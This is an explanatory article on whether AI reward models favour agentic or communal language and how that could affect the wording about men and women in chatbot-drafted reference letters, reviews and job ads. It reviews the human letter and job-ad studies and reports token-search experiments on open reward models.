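# Gendered consequences of reward models favoring agentic or communal language

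## Agentic and communal language, and what a reward model does

Agentic language is wording about achieving goals, competence, assertiveness and independence, such as "leader" or "ambitious". Communal language is wording about care, warmth and relationships, such as "supportive" or "kind". Psychologists have long found that people describe men in more agentic terms and women in more communal terms. Reward models are scoring systems that AI developers use to train chatbots, and some score one vocabulary higher than the other. Because people now use chatbots to draft references, job ads and performance reviews, this difference in scores could change how those documents describe men and women.

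Take a nurse called Anna who ran her ward's switch to new records software. Her manager asks a chatbot for a reference, and the chatbot could write either of these:

- Anna led the ward's switch to new records software and met every deadline.
- Anna supported her colleagues through the ward's switch to new records software.

Both sentences fit the same record. Suppose the score used to train the chatbot is slightly higher for sentences about leading than for sentences about supporting. The chatbot will then tend to write more about leading. It is much less obvious whether that helps Anna, and whether it does the same for a male nurse with an identical record.

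### Agency, communion and two kinds of stereotype

The psychologist David Bakan set out the concepts of agency and communion in *The Duality of Human Existence* (1966). He used "agency" for an organism's existence as an individual and "communion" for its participation in some larger whole. Abele, Ellemers and colleagues describe agency as "getting ahead" and communion as "getting along" in *Navigating the Social World* (2021). According to Madera, Hebl and Martin's *Gender and Letters of Recommendation for Academia* (2009), agentic behavior at work includes speaking assertively, influencing others and initiating tasks, while communal behavior includes helping others, accepting direction and maintaining relationships.

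Many psychologists write "competence" and "warmth" instead of "agency" and "communion". In the stereotype content model, people judge social groups by whether they seem to mean well (warmth) and seem able to act on their intentions (competence). These terms overlap with communion and agency but don't match them exactly. *Facets of the Fundamental Content Dimensions* (Abele, Hauke and colleagues, 2016) splits agency into competence ("intelligent", "capable") and assertiveness ("ambitious", "self-confident"), and communion into warmth ("friendly") and morality ("fair", "honest"). Self-ratings from 1,808 people in Europe, Australia, China and the United States fitted this division well.

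The split matters here because gender stereotypes apply to some parts of agency more than others. In *The Multiple Dimensions of Gender Stereotypes* (2019), Hentschel, Heilman and Peus asked 628 Americans to describe men, women or themselves. Both male and female raters saw men and women as equal in instrumental competence but saw women as less assertive. Alice Eagly and co-authors found a similar pattern in *Gender stereotypes have changed* (2020), which combined 16 nationally representative US polls from 1946 to 2018, with 30,093 respondents. Belief that the sexes are equally competent rose over that period, while men's advantage in perceived agency did not change and women's advantage in perceived communion grew. So a reward model that favors "skilled" and one that favors "forceful" both favor agentic language, but "forceful" belongs to the part of agency where Americans still see a difference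 between men and women.

Communal wording can also be an asset. Eagly told the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research that jobs increasingly reward social skills, which makes the perception of women as communal an advantage, though most leadership roles demand more agency than communion.

Those ratings and polls record descriptive stereotypes, which are beliefs about how men and women typically behave. Prescriptive stereotypes are beliefs about how they ought to behave. Koenig (2018), in *Comparing Prescriptive and Descriptive Gender Stereotypes About Children, Adults, and the Elderly*, measured both kinds in three studies with a total of 348 Americans, most of them White. Participants rated how desirable society finds each of 21 characteristics in males or females of a given age, except for some in the third study, who rated only how typical each characteristic is. For adults, the ratings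 matched the familiar beliefs that women should be communal and avoid dominance, and that men should be agentic and independent and avoid seeming weak, emotional or shy. A Chinese pilot study in *Fear of Backlash Moderates Female Senior Executives' Communion (but Not Agency)* also found that agency was prescribed for men and communion for women.

Koenig explains that defying a descriptive stereotype causes surprise, while defying a prescriptive one can provoke anger and then backlash, a social penalty such as dislike or a lost job offer. Psychologists disagree somewhat about how much agency the prescriptive stereotype of women forbids. Madera and colleagues describe a role that calls for communal qualities and not agentic ones, while Koenig says only dominant traits, such as aggression and arrogance, are forbidden. If Koenig is right, a letter that calls Anna capable should not defy the stereotype,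 but one that calls her forceful might.

### Counting words and classifying sentences

To determine whether a text or a reward model favors agentic or communal language, researchers need to turn wording into numbers. The older method uses a program such as LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count) to calculate what percentage of a text's words appear on a word list. In *The big two dictionaries*, Pietraszkiewicz, Formanowicz and colleagues (2019) built the Big Two dictionary, which has one list for agency and one for communion, and checked that its scores agreed with people's ratings and with related LIWC categories.

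A score is easy to work out by hand. Take just six entries: *achiev\**, *success* and *skills* for agency, and *love*, *friends* and *teachers* for communion. The asterisk lets any ending follow, so *achiev\** matches "achieved" and "achievement". Now score this sentence about Anna's student days:

*Anna achieved success, learned skills and made friends with teachers.*

It has ten words. Three match the agency entries and two match the communion entries, which gives 30% agentic and 20% communal. The trouble shows up with a second sentence, also ten words long:

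*Anna never achieved success and lacked skills, friends and teachers.*

This also gets 30% and 20%, because the list doesn't account for words like "never" or "lacked". It also counts "teachers" as communal even when the word only names a job, so a school's paperwork will score as warmer than a bank's for reasons that have little to do with its tone. Entries with an asterisk can also match unrelated words. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that *win\** would match "winter" and "wing", so they wrote out plausible endings by hand, which gave them 963 words.

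Real letters contain far fewer matches than these made-up sentences. In the 624 academic letters that Madera and colleagues scored with their own, shorter lists, agentic adjectives made up 0.81% of the words on average and communal adjectives 0.69%. At those rates, a 500-word letter contains about four agentic adjectives and three or four communal ones, so adding the word "confident" once changes the score noticeably.

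The newer method is to train a model on labeled examples and have it score whole sentences. Nikadon, Suitner and colleagues (2025) used this method in *BERTAgent* because word counts ignore context. They trained a small language model on texts that people had rated for agency. In BERTAgent's *Tutorial*, "We are motivated" scores 0.70 and "We are not motivated" scores −0.80. "Striving to achieve my goals" scores 0.73 and "struggling to achieve my goals" scores −0.67, although a word list containing *achiev\** would find the same match in both. The tool measures only agency, so a low score does not mean that a sentence is communal.

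Wan and Chang (2024), in *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*, built a classifier that labels sentences as agentic or communal. They had ChatGPT rewrite sentences from biographies in an agentic and a communal version, then asked two native English speakers to relabel the results and dropped the ambiguous cases. They trained the classifier on part of the resulting 3,724 sentences, and it labeled 91.69% of the test sentences correctly. Matching words against a list was only 46.65% accurate, which is worse than chance, probably because a sentence can be agentic without containing any word on the list.

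The 91.69% figure may overstate how well the classifier works on real letters. The test sentences came from the same ChatGPT rewriting as the training sentences, and a real letter has many lines like "Anna joined us in 2019", which are neither agentic nor communal but still get one of the two labels. An earlier classifier, from *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* (2023), reached about 90% on its own test set but only 66.49% when Wan and Chang tried it on theirs.

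With either method, researchers can compare texts about men with texts about women. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a study of student essays written with AI help, gives each essay an agency score, the share of its sentences that Wan and Chang's classifier labels agentic, and then takes a difference:

agency gap = average score for texts about men − average score for texts about women

If 70% of the sentences about men and 60% of those about women are agentic, the gap is 0.10. The gap does not measure how agentic the language is overall, since letters about men and letters about women could both be overwhelmingly agentic and have no gap.

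### How a reward model learns its scores and what they do

A chatbot starts as a base model, a language model trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. To make it useful, developers need a measure of which answers are better, and nobody can write that measure down as a rule. So they collect preference pairs, each with two responses to the same prompt and a label from a person or another AI that marks the better one. The two public collections that Christian and colleagues used hold about 77,000 and 850,000 pairs.

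The reward model learns from these labels. It is usually a language model too, adapted so that it puts out a single number for a response instead of more text. The standard way to connect the numbers to the labels is the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians devised for ranking competitors from head-to-head contests. If response A has the score r(A) and response B the score r(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

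Suppose the sentence in which Anna led the switch scores 1.2 and the one in which she supported her colleagues scores 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^(−0.8)), or about 0.69. This means the reward model predicts that a labeler would pick the sentence about leading 69% of the time. Training compares such predictions with the labelers' actual choices. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeler's choice. It is about 0.37 if the labeler picked the sentence about leading and about 1.17 if the labeler picked the one about supporting. In the second case, training pushes the two scores toward the opposite order. The scores settle after many thousands of pairs.

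The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 5 to the scores of both of Anna's sentences leaves it at 69%, so saying that a reward model "favors agentic language" always means comparing that language with some alternative wording. The formula also contains nothing about agency, communion or gender. A preference for either vocabulary can come from the labelers' choices or from the base model. Christian and colleagues trained reward models on identical preference pairs and found that those built on Meta's Llama ranked agency words higher, while those built on Google's Gemma ranked communion words higher.

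Once trained, the reward model helps to train the writing model, the one that will actually draft Anna's reference. The writing model produces responses, the reward model scores them, and the training process makes high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where the writing model began. Christian and colleagues give the result that this process approximates:

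new probability = old probability × e^(β × reward) / Z

Here β sets how strongly the reward affects the probabilities, and Z is a constant that makes them add up to 1. Suppose the writing model originally described Anna as supporting colleagues 60% of the time and as leading 40% of the time, with no other options. With the scores above and β at 1, the sentence about leading rises from 40% to about 60%. With β at 2, it rises to about 77%. The same modest difference in scores can therefore change the wording slightly or heavily depending on β, which the reader of the letter never sees.

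Developers can also use the score without further training. The writing model drafts several versions, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. The reward model's preference for one vocabulary would then show in the text even though the writing model had not changed.

### The links in the argument

A reward preference can have consequences for men and women only if four conditions hold. No study has yet tested all four together, and good evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

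1. A reward preference exists. Some reward models score agentic wording above communal wording, or the reverse, when the two responses are otherwise comparable.
2. The preference reaches the text. It has to get through the rest of training, and through whatever the user asks for, and still show in finished letters, ads and reviews.
3. It reaches men and women unequally. The plainest case is a gender-dependent reward preference, where the bonus for a word like "decisive" changes with the gender of the person described. A uniform reward preference gives everyone the same bonus. It could still have unequal results if the writing model's drafts about men and women differed to begin with, or if readers take the same word differently in a man's letter and a woman's.
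4. Readers act on it. An employer, a selection committee or a screening program has to treat Anna differently because her letter says "led" where it might have said "supported".

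## Gendered wording in letters, reviews and job ads written by people

Language models learn to write from human text, so any difference between their drafts about men and women probably starts with what people write about each other. Researchers have counted agentic and communal words in thousands of real reference letters and job ads, and found the expected gap in some collections but not in others. Where letters do show a gap, it is often about one word per letter, and it's doubtful that such a small difference changes who gets hired.

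### Letters for psychology jobs

Madera and colleagues obtained their 624 letters from the psychology department of a research university in the southern United States. The letters supported 194 applicants for eight junior faculty positions between 1998 and 2006. Of the applicants whose sex the researchers could identify, 89 were women and 103 were men. Men wrote about 70% of the letters.

The researchers scored each letter in four ways. Two measures were their own short lists of adjectives, a communal list with words like "kind", "helpful" and "nurturing" and an agentic list with words like "assertive", "ambitious" and "intellectual". The other two were much broader indexes based on categories built into LIWC, the word-counting program. The "social-communal" index counted words that refer to other people, including "colleagues", "children" and "her". The "agentic orientation" index counted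 words about thinking, moving and achieving, such as "know", "do" and "earn". Each index matched 7% to 8% of the words in a typical letter, far more than the adjective lists did.

A woman's letter might differ from a man's because her record differs, so Madera and colleagues adjusted for each applicant's total publications, first-author publications, honors, courses taught, years in graduate school, years as a postdoc and the position applied for. They also used a statistical model that accounts for each applicant having several letters.

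After these adjustments, letters for women had more communal adjectives (β = −0.16) and more words about other people (β = −0.12), and letters for men had more agentic adjectives (β = 0.16). The letters did not differ significantly by gender on the agentic orientation index (β = 0.04). Here β is a standardized coefficient, for which 0 means no relationship. Women were coded as 1 and men as 2, so a negative β means the measure was higher in letters for women.

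It helps to turn these coefficients back into words. The share of communal adjectives had a standard deviation of 0.30 percentage points across applicants, and the gender code had one of 0.50, so a coefficient of 0.16 corresponds to roughly

0.16 × 0.30 / 0.50 ≈ 0.10 percentage points

In a letter of 700 words, the communal difference is less than one extra adjective, and the agentic difference is about the same size. Madera and colleagues accept that the effect is small, but argue that small differences can compound over time and that one or two words can matter when a letter contains so few of these adjectives.

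There are two reasons to be careful with these measures. The index of words about other people includes words like "child" and "mother", which a letter will contain if the applicant studies families. The scores also matched readers' impressions only weakly. Three people who did not know the study's hypotheses rated how agentic and how communal each applicant sounded. Their ratings correlated at 0.17 with the agentic adjectives and 0.19 with the communal ones, so the word counts account for only 3% to 4% of the variation in the ratings. The real gap in how the letters portrayed men and women could therefore be larger or smaller than the gap in word counts.

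### A larger collection without the gap

Bernstein, Macy and colleagues (2021) expected to find more bias in a field with few women. For *Assessing Gender Bias in Particle Physics and Social Science Recommendations*, they collected 2,206 recommendation letters for jobs at the assistant professor level, from searches between 2011 and 2017. There were 1,161 letters for experimental particle physics at Fermilab, a US national laboratory, and 1,045 for psychology and sociology at Cornell University. Women make up about 15% of faculty in particle physics and more than 60% of PhDs in psychology and sociology. The team removed the letterheads before counting words, because university branding often contains agentic ones.

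They took their agentic and communal lists from earlier studies, including the one by Madera and colleagues. An earlier version of the paper, *Novel Measures Reveal Subtle Gender Bias in Academic Job Recommendations* (2021), gives the average share of each letter's words that matched:

| Field and writer | Agentic, letters for men | Agentic, letters for women | Communal, letters for men | Communal, letters for women |
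|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, male writers | 1.42% | 1.36% | 1.20% | 1.25% |
| Physics, female writers | 1.45% | 1.47% | 1.24% | 1.20% |
| Social science, male writers | 1.07% | 1.09% | 1.17% | 1.20% |
| Social science, female writers | 1.15% | 1.09% | 1.29% | 1.32% |

None of these differences between men and women is statistically significant. Nor did the writers use more "standout" words, such as "outstanding", for men.

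A few other word lists did show differences in physics. Women wrote more positively about female candidates than about male ones, and men used fewer negative words about women than about men. Men also used more "grindstone" words, which describe hard work, about women. Some earlier researchers read these words as a backhanded compliment that implies effort in place of talent. But physicists used them more than social scientists did about candidates of both sexes, so in physics they may be praise. Bernstein and colleagues ran 44 such tests and would expect about two false positives. None of the word-list differences between male and female candidates would remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

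These results contradict the psychology letters less sharply than they seem to. In letters by male physicists, agentic words were 0.06 percentage points more common for men. The standard errors in the earlier version put the 95% range for that difference at about −0.03 to 0.15, so a gap of 0.1, the size that Madera and colleagues found, fits inside it. For male social scientists the range is about −0.10 to 0.06, which leaves little room for an agentic gap of that size. A communal gap of 0.1 would still be possible in their letters. (These ranges treat every letter as independent. Allowing for several letters per candidate would probably widen them.)

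Bernstein and colleagues suspected that the word lists could hide gender differences. If writers call women "creative" and men "innovative", a list that contains both words will show no difference. So the team searched the letters for individual words that writers used unevenly for men and women. After they removed pronouns, common function words and words with little or no gender difference, 405 were left. A physicist and a social scientist on the team reviewed these separately, without knowing which sex each word was used for more often, and agreed on 63 that expressed a judgment of the candidate. For each of the 63, the team compared the share of men's and women's letters that used it or a closely related word.

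They found 27 terms with a gender difference, and the direction depended on the field. In physics, 9 of 11 terms were more common in letters for men. In social science, 12 of 16 were more common in letters for women. Several of the terms are agentic, and they don't all lean the way the stereotype predicts:

- In social science, 15% of letters for women mentioned ambition and 15% mentioned initiative, against 10% of letters for men in each case. Success came up in 50% of letters for women and 42% of those for men.
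- In physics, "intellectual" and its relatives appeared in 13% of letters for men and 5% of those for women. This word is on Madera and colleagues' agentic list.
- "Brilliant" went the other way in physics, with 9% of letters for women and 3% of those for men.

With so many words compared, some of these differences are surely due to chance. Only three of the 27 would pass a much stricter test: "physicist" and "intellectual", which physicists used more for men, and "commitment", which social scientists used more for women. Bernstein and colleagues rely instead on the overall pattern, since chance differences should favor each sex equally often. They put the probability of the physics result at 0.027, but that is the chance of exactly 2 terms in 11 favoring women. A split at least that lopsided, in either direction, would occur by chance about 6.5% of the time, and one at least as lopsided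 as the social science split about 7.7%. The reversal between the two fields is interesting, but it needs to be confirmed in a second data set.

The team also read all the letters and found personal remarks that were not on any of the word lists. Female social scientists described some male candidates as "lovable", "charming" or "adorable". Depending on the definition, 5% to 10% of social science letters from women contained such remarks, about candidates of both sexes.

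Their other new measure was the writer's status, and they found that senior professors were as likely as junior ones to be writing for a woman.

### Why the letter studies disagree

The difference between physics and psychology can't be the full explanation, because about 80% of the social science letters from Cornell were also for psychology. Other differences between the two studies matter more.

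The two studies' results may differ partly because the letters were written at different times. The letters Madera and colleagues studied date from 1998 to 2006, and Bernstein and colleagues suggest that growing attention to gender bias has since changed how academics write. That is plausible, but neither team followed a single department over the years, so the studies can't separate a change over time from a difference between universities.

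The word lists may also differ. Communal words made up at least 1.17% of the words in every group of letters at Fermilab and Cornell, but only 0.69% in the earlier psychology letters. The later team probably counted some words the earlier one did not.

Madera and colleagues adjusted for publications and the rest of an applicant's record, while Bernstein and colleagues compared unadjusted averages. Before adjustment, the correlation between gender and agentic adjectives in the letters Madera and colleagues studied was 0.11, which is not significant. The adjustment probably widened the gap partly because men in that sample had spent longer as postdocs, and letters for applicants with long postdocs had fewer agentic adjectives. The correlation for communal adjectives was significant without any adjustment. In the unadjusted numbers, then, neither set of psychology letters shows a clear agentic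 gap, and the remaining disagreement is about communal words.

Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the communal gap may also come from who writes for whom. At Cornell, men wrote 68% of the letters for male candidates and 49% of those for female candidates. Female social scientists also used more communal words about candidates of either gender, by about 0.09 percentage points. Letters for women would therefore look more communal even if every writer treated men and women alike. This effect exists but is too small to explain the gap that Madera and colleagues found. Multiplying the 19-point difference in who writes by 0.09 gives less than 0.02 percentage points, under a fifth of that gap. Their model also already included the writer's gender.

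Neither study fully controls for merit, since the women in either sample may have been better or worse candidates than the men in ways that a publication count doesn't capture. Bernstein and colleagues examined 918 letters for 234 candidates who had letters from both men and women. This comparison can show whether male and female writers describe the same person differently, but not whether the male and female candidates were equally good.

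Medical letters give a similarly mixed picture. Bernstein and colleagues summarize several studies of them:

- Trix and Psenka studied about 300 letters for medical school faculty from the mid-1990s. Letters for men repeated standout terms more often, and letters for women had twice as many phrases that raise doubts. They had letters only for applicants who got the job.
- Messner and Shimahara studied 763 letters for a head and neck surgery residency at Stanford. Letters for women had more communal terms, such as "compassionate" and "team player", but there was no difference in standout terms or doubts.
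- Li and colleagues studied 237 letters for an emergency medicine residency at Northwestern. Letters for women had more communal terms and also more words about ability.
- Powers and colleagues studied 2,625 letters for an orthopedic surgery residency. They found small differences in traditional letters and none in letters that followed a standard form.
- Kobayashi and colleagues studied 2,834 orthopedic letters and found similar language for men and women, with minor differences that favored women.

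In these studies, the evidence that writers use more communal words for women is stronger than the evidence that they use fewer agentic ones. Letters for women had more communal words in psychology and two medical specialties, but not at Cornell or Fermilab. The emergency medicine letters also had more praise of ability for women than for men. This fits US polls in which people now see the sexes as equally competent but women as more communal. If other references follow the same pattern, a manager writing for Anna would be slightly more likely to call her supportive than if she were a man, and about as likely to call her capable.

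All of these letters come from universities and hospitals. Managers, by contrast, write performance reviews for their employer's own use, often on a set form, and the employee may read them. The orthopedic letters suggest that a form can shrink gender differences, so a gap measured in free-form academic letters may not carry over to reviews.

### Gendered wording in real job ads

A job ad describes an ideal candidate, who can sound more like one sex than the other. US newspapers once sorted job ads into separate columns for men and women, a practice that ended by 1973. In *Evidence That Gendered Wording in Job Advertisements Exists and Sustains Gender Inequality*, Gaucher, Friesen and Kay (2011) asked whether job ads still contained subtler signals of gender. They compiled lists of "masculine" words, such as "leader", "competitive" and "dominant", and "feminine" words, such as "support",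 "understand" and "interpersonal". They drew the words from published lists of agentic and communal words and of traits that people associate with men and women, so the masculine list overlaps heavily with agentic words and the feminine list with communal ones.

Their first study covered 493 ads from Canada's two leading job sites. The ads were for six occupations with mostly male workers, such as plumber and engineer, and five with mostly female workers, such as nurse and bookkeeper. Masculine words made up 0.97% of the ads for male-dominated jobs and 0.70% of the ads for female-dominated ones. The difference is about one word in 370, or 0.4 standard deviations, which psychologists would call small to medium. The share of feminine words did not differ significantly (0.57% and 0.67%, respectively).

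The second study repeated the count on 3,640 ads for student work placements at the University of Waterloo, comparing ads aimed at male-dominated faculties, such as engineering, with ads aimed at female-dominated ones, such as arts. The result was similar but smaller. Masculine words made up 1.12% of the wording in ads for male-dominated faculties and 0.91% in ads for female-dominated ones, while feminine words were almost equal at 0.67% and 0.65%.

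Gaucher and colleagues found extra masculine words in ads for men's jobs but no extra feminine words in ads for women's jobs, and they use this pattern to choose between two theories. Social role theory holds that people associate a job with the traits of whoever usually does it, which predicts both differences. Social dominance theory holds that institutions tend to preserve existing hierarchies, which requires only that something discourage women from entering men's jobs. The pattern therefore fits social dominance theory better. The researchers don't think employers word ads this way on purpose.

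Ads for engineers and programmers may score as masculine just because they describe the work, and the counts can't rule this out. Gaucher and colleagues treat "analyze markets" as more masculine than "understanding markets", but engineers and programmers analyze things as part of their job.

### Do communal words lower an applicant's ratings?

A gap in wording matters to applicants only if readers respond to it. In their second study, Madera and colleagues gave the psychology letters to six psychology professors. Each professor read 100 letters that none of the others read, plus 25 that all six read so the researchers could check how well they agreed. The researchers had removed names and schools and replaced every "he" or "she" with "he/she". For each letter, the professors rated how hireable the applicant seemed on a nine-point scale.

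Letters with more communal language got lower ratings (β = −0.28). Neither agentic language (β = 0.09) nor the applicant's actual gender (β = 0.04) made a significant difference. Madera and colleagues suggest that readers may assume academics are agentic, or may judge agency from any publications the letter mentions. If that's right, removing "nurturing" from a letter might help the applicant more than adding "ambitious", which would do little.

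The professors couldn't see anyone's gender, so they couldn't penalize applicants for being women. They rated communal letters lower for everybody, and women had more of those letters. Madera and colleagues estimated this indirect effect with a path model, which multiplies the link from gender to wording by the link from wording to ratings. Based on their coefficients, the effect lowered women's ratings by about 0.2 points on the nine-point scale, too little to produce a significant difference between the ratings of men and women overall.

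The link between wording and ratings is also a correlation, because the researchers changed the letters only to hide identities. Letters with more communal language tended to be about people with fewer publications (a correlation of −0.28), and people with more publications got higher ratings (0.46). The researchers adjusted for the number of publications but not for their quality. A professor with little research to praise may write instead about how pleasant the applicant is to work with. In that case the communal words would reflect a weaker recommendation, and deleting them wouldn't improve the applicant's rating.

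A later experiment does show that wording can cause lower ratings, but for a different kind of wording. Madera, Hebl and colleagues (2018), in *Raising Doubt in Letters of Recommendation for Academia*, went back to the same 624 letters to look for "doubt raisers", which are phrases that make a reader question the applicant. They defined four types:

- negativity, which points out a weakness
- hedging, such as "might make a good colleague"
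- faint praise, such as "needs only minimum supervision"
- irrelevant information, such as a remark that the applicant is active in church

Three coders who didn't know the applicants' gender counted the doubt raisers in each letter. Letters for women averaged 0.69 and letters for men averaged 0.55. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for ten features of the applicants and letters, and male and female writers showed it equally. Similar shares of letters for women (54%) and men (51%) had at least one doubt raiser, but 13% of letters for women had two or more, compared with 7% for men.

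The researchers then sent an invented letter to 305 professors from various universities and disciplines, varying one sentence and the applicant's gender. The control version, in which the writer believed the applicant would be "a solid independent researcher", scored 3.78 on a seven-point scale of research competence. The score fell to 2.89 when the writer admitted that the applicant lacked the skills to be the best researcher the reader had ever seen, and to 3.43 when the writer hedged. Faint praise and an irrelevant remark about skiing and photography had no reliable effect. The penalties were the same for men and women, and ratings of teaching did not change.

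Since the professors read otherwise identical letters, the sentence caused the drop. For an applicant whose letter contains such a sentence, losing 0.9 points is serious. The average cost to women is far smaller. Negativity appeared in 14% of letters for women and 10% of those for men, and hedging in 20% and 15%. If the experiment's penalties apply to those letters, the difference in frequency costs women

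0.04 × 0.89 + 0.05 × 0.35 ≈ 0.05 points

per letter on the seven-point scale. And a sentence about lacking skills tells the reader something much blunter than a switch from "led" to "supported" does. The experiment shows that professors react to doubts about ability. It doesn't test whether they would react to a communal word in a letter that was equally positive.

### Does masculine wording keep women from applying?

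Gaucher and colleagues ran experiments on the wording of job ads. They wrote masculine and feminine versions of ads for six jobs: engineer, plumber, nurse, administrative assistant, real estate agent and retail sales manager. In the nurse ad, the employer offered "superior medical treatment tailored to each individual patient" in the masculine version and health care "sympathetic to the needs of our patients" in the feminine version.

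In their third study, 43 psychology students each read six job ads, three with masculine wording and three with feminine wording, and estimated what percentage of the people who worked there were women. The average estimate was 43% for the masculine ads and 49% for the feminine ones. The wording had about the same effect whether the job was typically male or typically female.

The fourth study asked 96 students how appealing the jobs were and whether they would fit in. On a seven-point scale, women rated the masculine ads 4.16 for appeal and 3.98 for belonging, and the feminine ads 4.50 and 4.31. Men found the masculine ads slightly more appealing, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and the wording didn't affect their sense of belonging. When the researchers asked the students what had influenced their answers, nobody mentioned the wording.

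The fifth study tested an alternative explanation, that masculine wording makes women doubt they have the skills. In it, 118 women read a single ad for a real estate agent. Average appeal was 4.34 for the feminine version and 3.86 for the masculine one. Women's sense of belonging was also lower with the masculine version, at 3.71 compared with 4.09, but their confidence in their own skills hardly differed. In the study's statistical model, the drop in belonging accounted for about 60% of the drop in appeal. That figure is less certain than the effect on appeal, because the women rated belonging and appeal in the same sitting and the experiment didn't vary belonging separately.

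These experiments show that wording can change how women see a job, but the test ads differed in wording far more than real ads did. Masculine words made up 8.4% of the masculine test ads and almost none of the feminine ones. In the real ads from the first study, the difference between male-dominated and female-dominated jobs was 0.27 percentage points, about 30 times smaller. If the effect shrinks in proportion, the 0.48-point drop in the fifth study would be less than 0.02 points for real ads.

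Gaucher and colleagues reply that job seekers read dozens or hundreds of ads, so many small effects could add up to a large one. This might well be true of a woman's impression of engineering as a whole. If so, an employer who rewords one ad can't do much to change that impression. The researchers also acknowledge that their readers were students and that nobody applied for a job. They warn that more feminine wording in an ad could attract more women but then lead employers to expect warmth, which might count against assertive applicants (a form of backlash).

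In *The Gendering of Job Postings in the Online Recruitment Process* (2023), Emilio Castilla and Hye Jin Rho later examined whether the wording of job ads affects who applies. They first analyzed two years of records from an online recruiting platform, covering 487,000 job seekers and 296,000 US postings, according to the recruiting trade publication ERE. MIT Sloan, the business school where Castilla teaches, reports that they found making the language more gender-neutral had a negligible practical effect on whether men and women applied.

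Castilla and Rho then ran a field experiment, described in WIA Report's *Study Finds That Altering Gender-Based Language in Job Postings Does Little* (2023). They randomly assigned 2,500 job seekers to a masculine, feminine or neutral version of the same posting, and to a recruiter who was male, female or of no stated gender. Neither the wording nor the recruiter's gender had a statistically significant effect on women's probability of applying. MIT Sloan quotes them as concluding that posting language and recruiter gender have "no effects that matter in practice".

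The experiment and the platform data in their work make up for each other's weaknesses. If the 2,500 people were split evenly, each wording group had about 830, not all of them women, so the experiment alone could miss a change of a few percentage points. The platform data are large enough to detect small changes, but employers chose their own wording, so other features of the jobs could hide or mimic an effect. Because the two agree, they are fairly strong evidence that rewording a single ad does little. They don't rule out the slow, cumulative effect that Gaucher and colleagues have in mind.

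Castilla suggests that a shortage of female applicants has more to do with the gender people associate with an occupation, or with a company culture that seems masculine, than with the wording of job ads. *Language in job advertisements and the reproduction of labor force gender and racial segregation* points out that the makeup of a labor force can also shape how employers word their ads. An engineering firm with few women may write "competitive" because of who already works there, and women may stay away for the same reason, regardless of the ad's wording.

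## Which reward models prefer agentic words and which prefer communal ones

People wrote all of those letters and ads. When a chatbot writes them, the wording also depends on the reward model that helped train it. In tests of open reward models, those based on Llama ranked agentic words higher than those based on Gemma did. One based on Alibaba's Qwen leaned even further toward communal words than Gemma's. But these tests used one-word answers to questions about the best or worst thing in the world, so the results may not hold for a reference letter for Anna.

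### Scoring every possible answer

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and other symbols from a fixed vocabulary. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens and Llama 3's has about 128,000. A computer can try them all, which is what Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, did. They call the method exhaustive token search, and it has four steps:

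1. Choose a question that calls for a short answer, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"
2. Attach one token as the answer and have the reward model score it.
3. Repeat this for every token in the vocabulary.
4. Rank the tokens by score.

With this method, researchers don't have to guess which words might score well, but they can only study very short answers, since the number of possible answers multiplies with every added token.

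The team searched ten open reward models that did well on RewardBench, a benchmark that tests how often a reward model picks the better of two responses. Two of the models came from the same developer, who trained them on the same preference data, but one was based on Gemma and the other on Llama. These are their highest-scoring words, leaving out repeats that differ only in capital letters or spaces:

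| Gemma-based model | Score | Llama-based model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOVE | 4.56 | freedom | 3.36 |
| felicity | 4.47 | LOVE | 3.25 |
| sonder | 4.22 | LIFE | 3.20 |
| Wonder | 4.19 | CONNECTION | 2.97 |
| HOPE | 4.16 | imagination | 2.84 |
| bliss | 3.92 | Opportunity | 2.64 |

"Sonder" is a recently coined word for the realization that every passerby has a life as vivid as one's own. Each model has its own scale, so a 4 in one column can't be compared with a 3 in the other.

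Christian and colleagues describe the Llama-based list as more individualistic and active, and the Gemma-based list as more interdependent and emotional. That's fair, but "LOVE" and "CONNECTION" are also near the top of the Llama-based list. "Freedom" scores only 0.11 points higher than "LOVE", so under the Bradley-Terry formula the Llama-based model predicts that a labeler would choose "freedom" about 53% of the time. Lowercase "love" scores only 2.28, and against that version the prediction rises to about 75%. Capitalizing "love" therefore changes the score far more than replacing "LOVE" with "freedom" does.

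The Gemma-based model prefers "LOVE" more clearly. "Freedom" is not among its 21 highest-scoring tokens, so it scores at least 0.7 points below "LOVE", and the model would predict that a labeler picks "LOVE" over "freedom" at least 67% of the time.

The team also used the ten models to score about 7,500 things, people and concepts from a website where visitors vote on which of two items ranks higher. Five models scored "Unconditional love" above everything else on the list, including freedom. At least three of those five are Llama-based, because two of the four Gemma-based models scored "Compassion" and "Imagination" highest.

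The 2025 study compared the token rankings of every pair of models and found that pairs with the same base model agreed more. The base model alone accounted for about 27% of the variation. But models with similar positions on the RewardBench leaderboard also agreed more. Once the researchers included leaderboard position, the separate effect of the base model was small, with a p-value below 0.10 but not below the usual threshold for statistical significance. Because the comparison covers only ten models, it is at most suggestive evidence of a cause.

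### Ten reward models and 54 questions

In their 2026 study, Christian and colleagues measured the difference between agentic and communal words directly. They used the same ten reward models, six based on Llama and four on Gemma, and took words from the Big Two dictionary. Typical agency words were "success", "skills" and "capability", and typical communion words were "love", "friends" and "relationships". (The paper gives two counts for the words it used here, 263 in the main text and 162 nouns in an appendix.)

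They also expanded the set of questions to 54, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. The 27 positive versions combine three adjectives ("greatest", "best" and "most good"), three endings ("ever", "of all time" and "in the world") and three ways of asking for a single word. The negative versions follow the same pattern.

For each model and question, the researchers ranked the words by score and took the median rank of the agency words and of the communion words. Ranks allow comparison across models, each of which has its own scale, and medians keep one extreme word like "LOVE" from determining the result.

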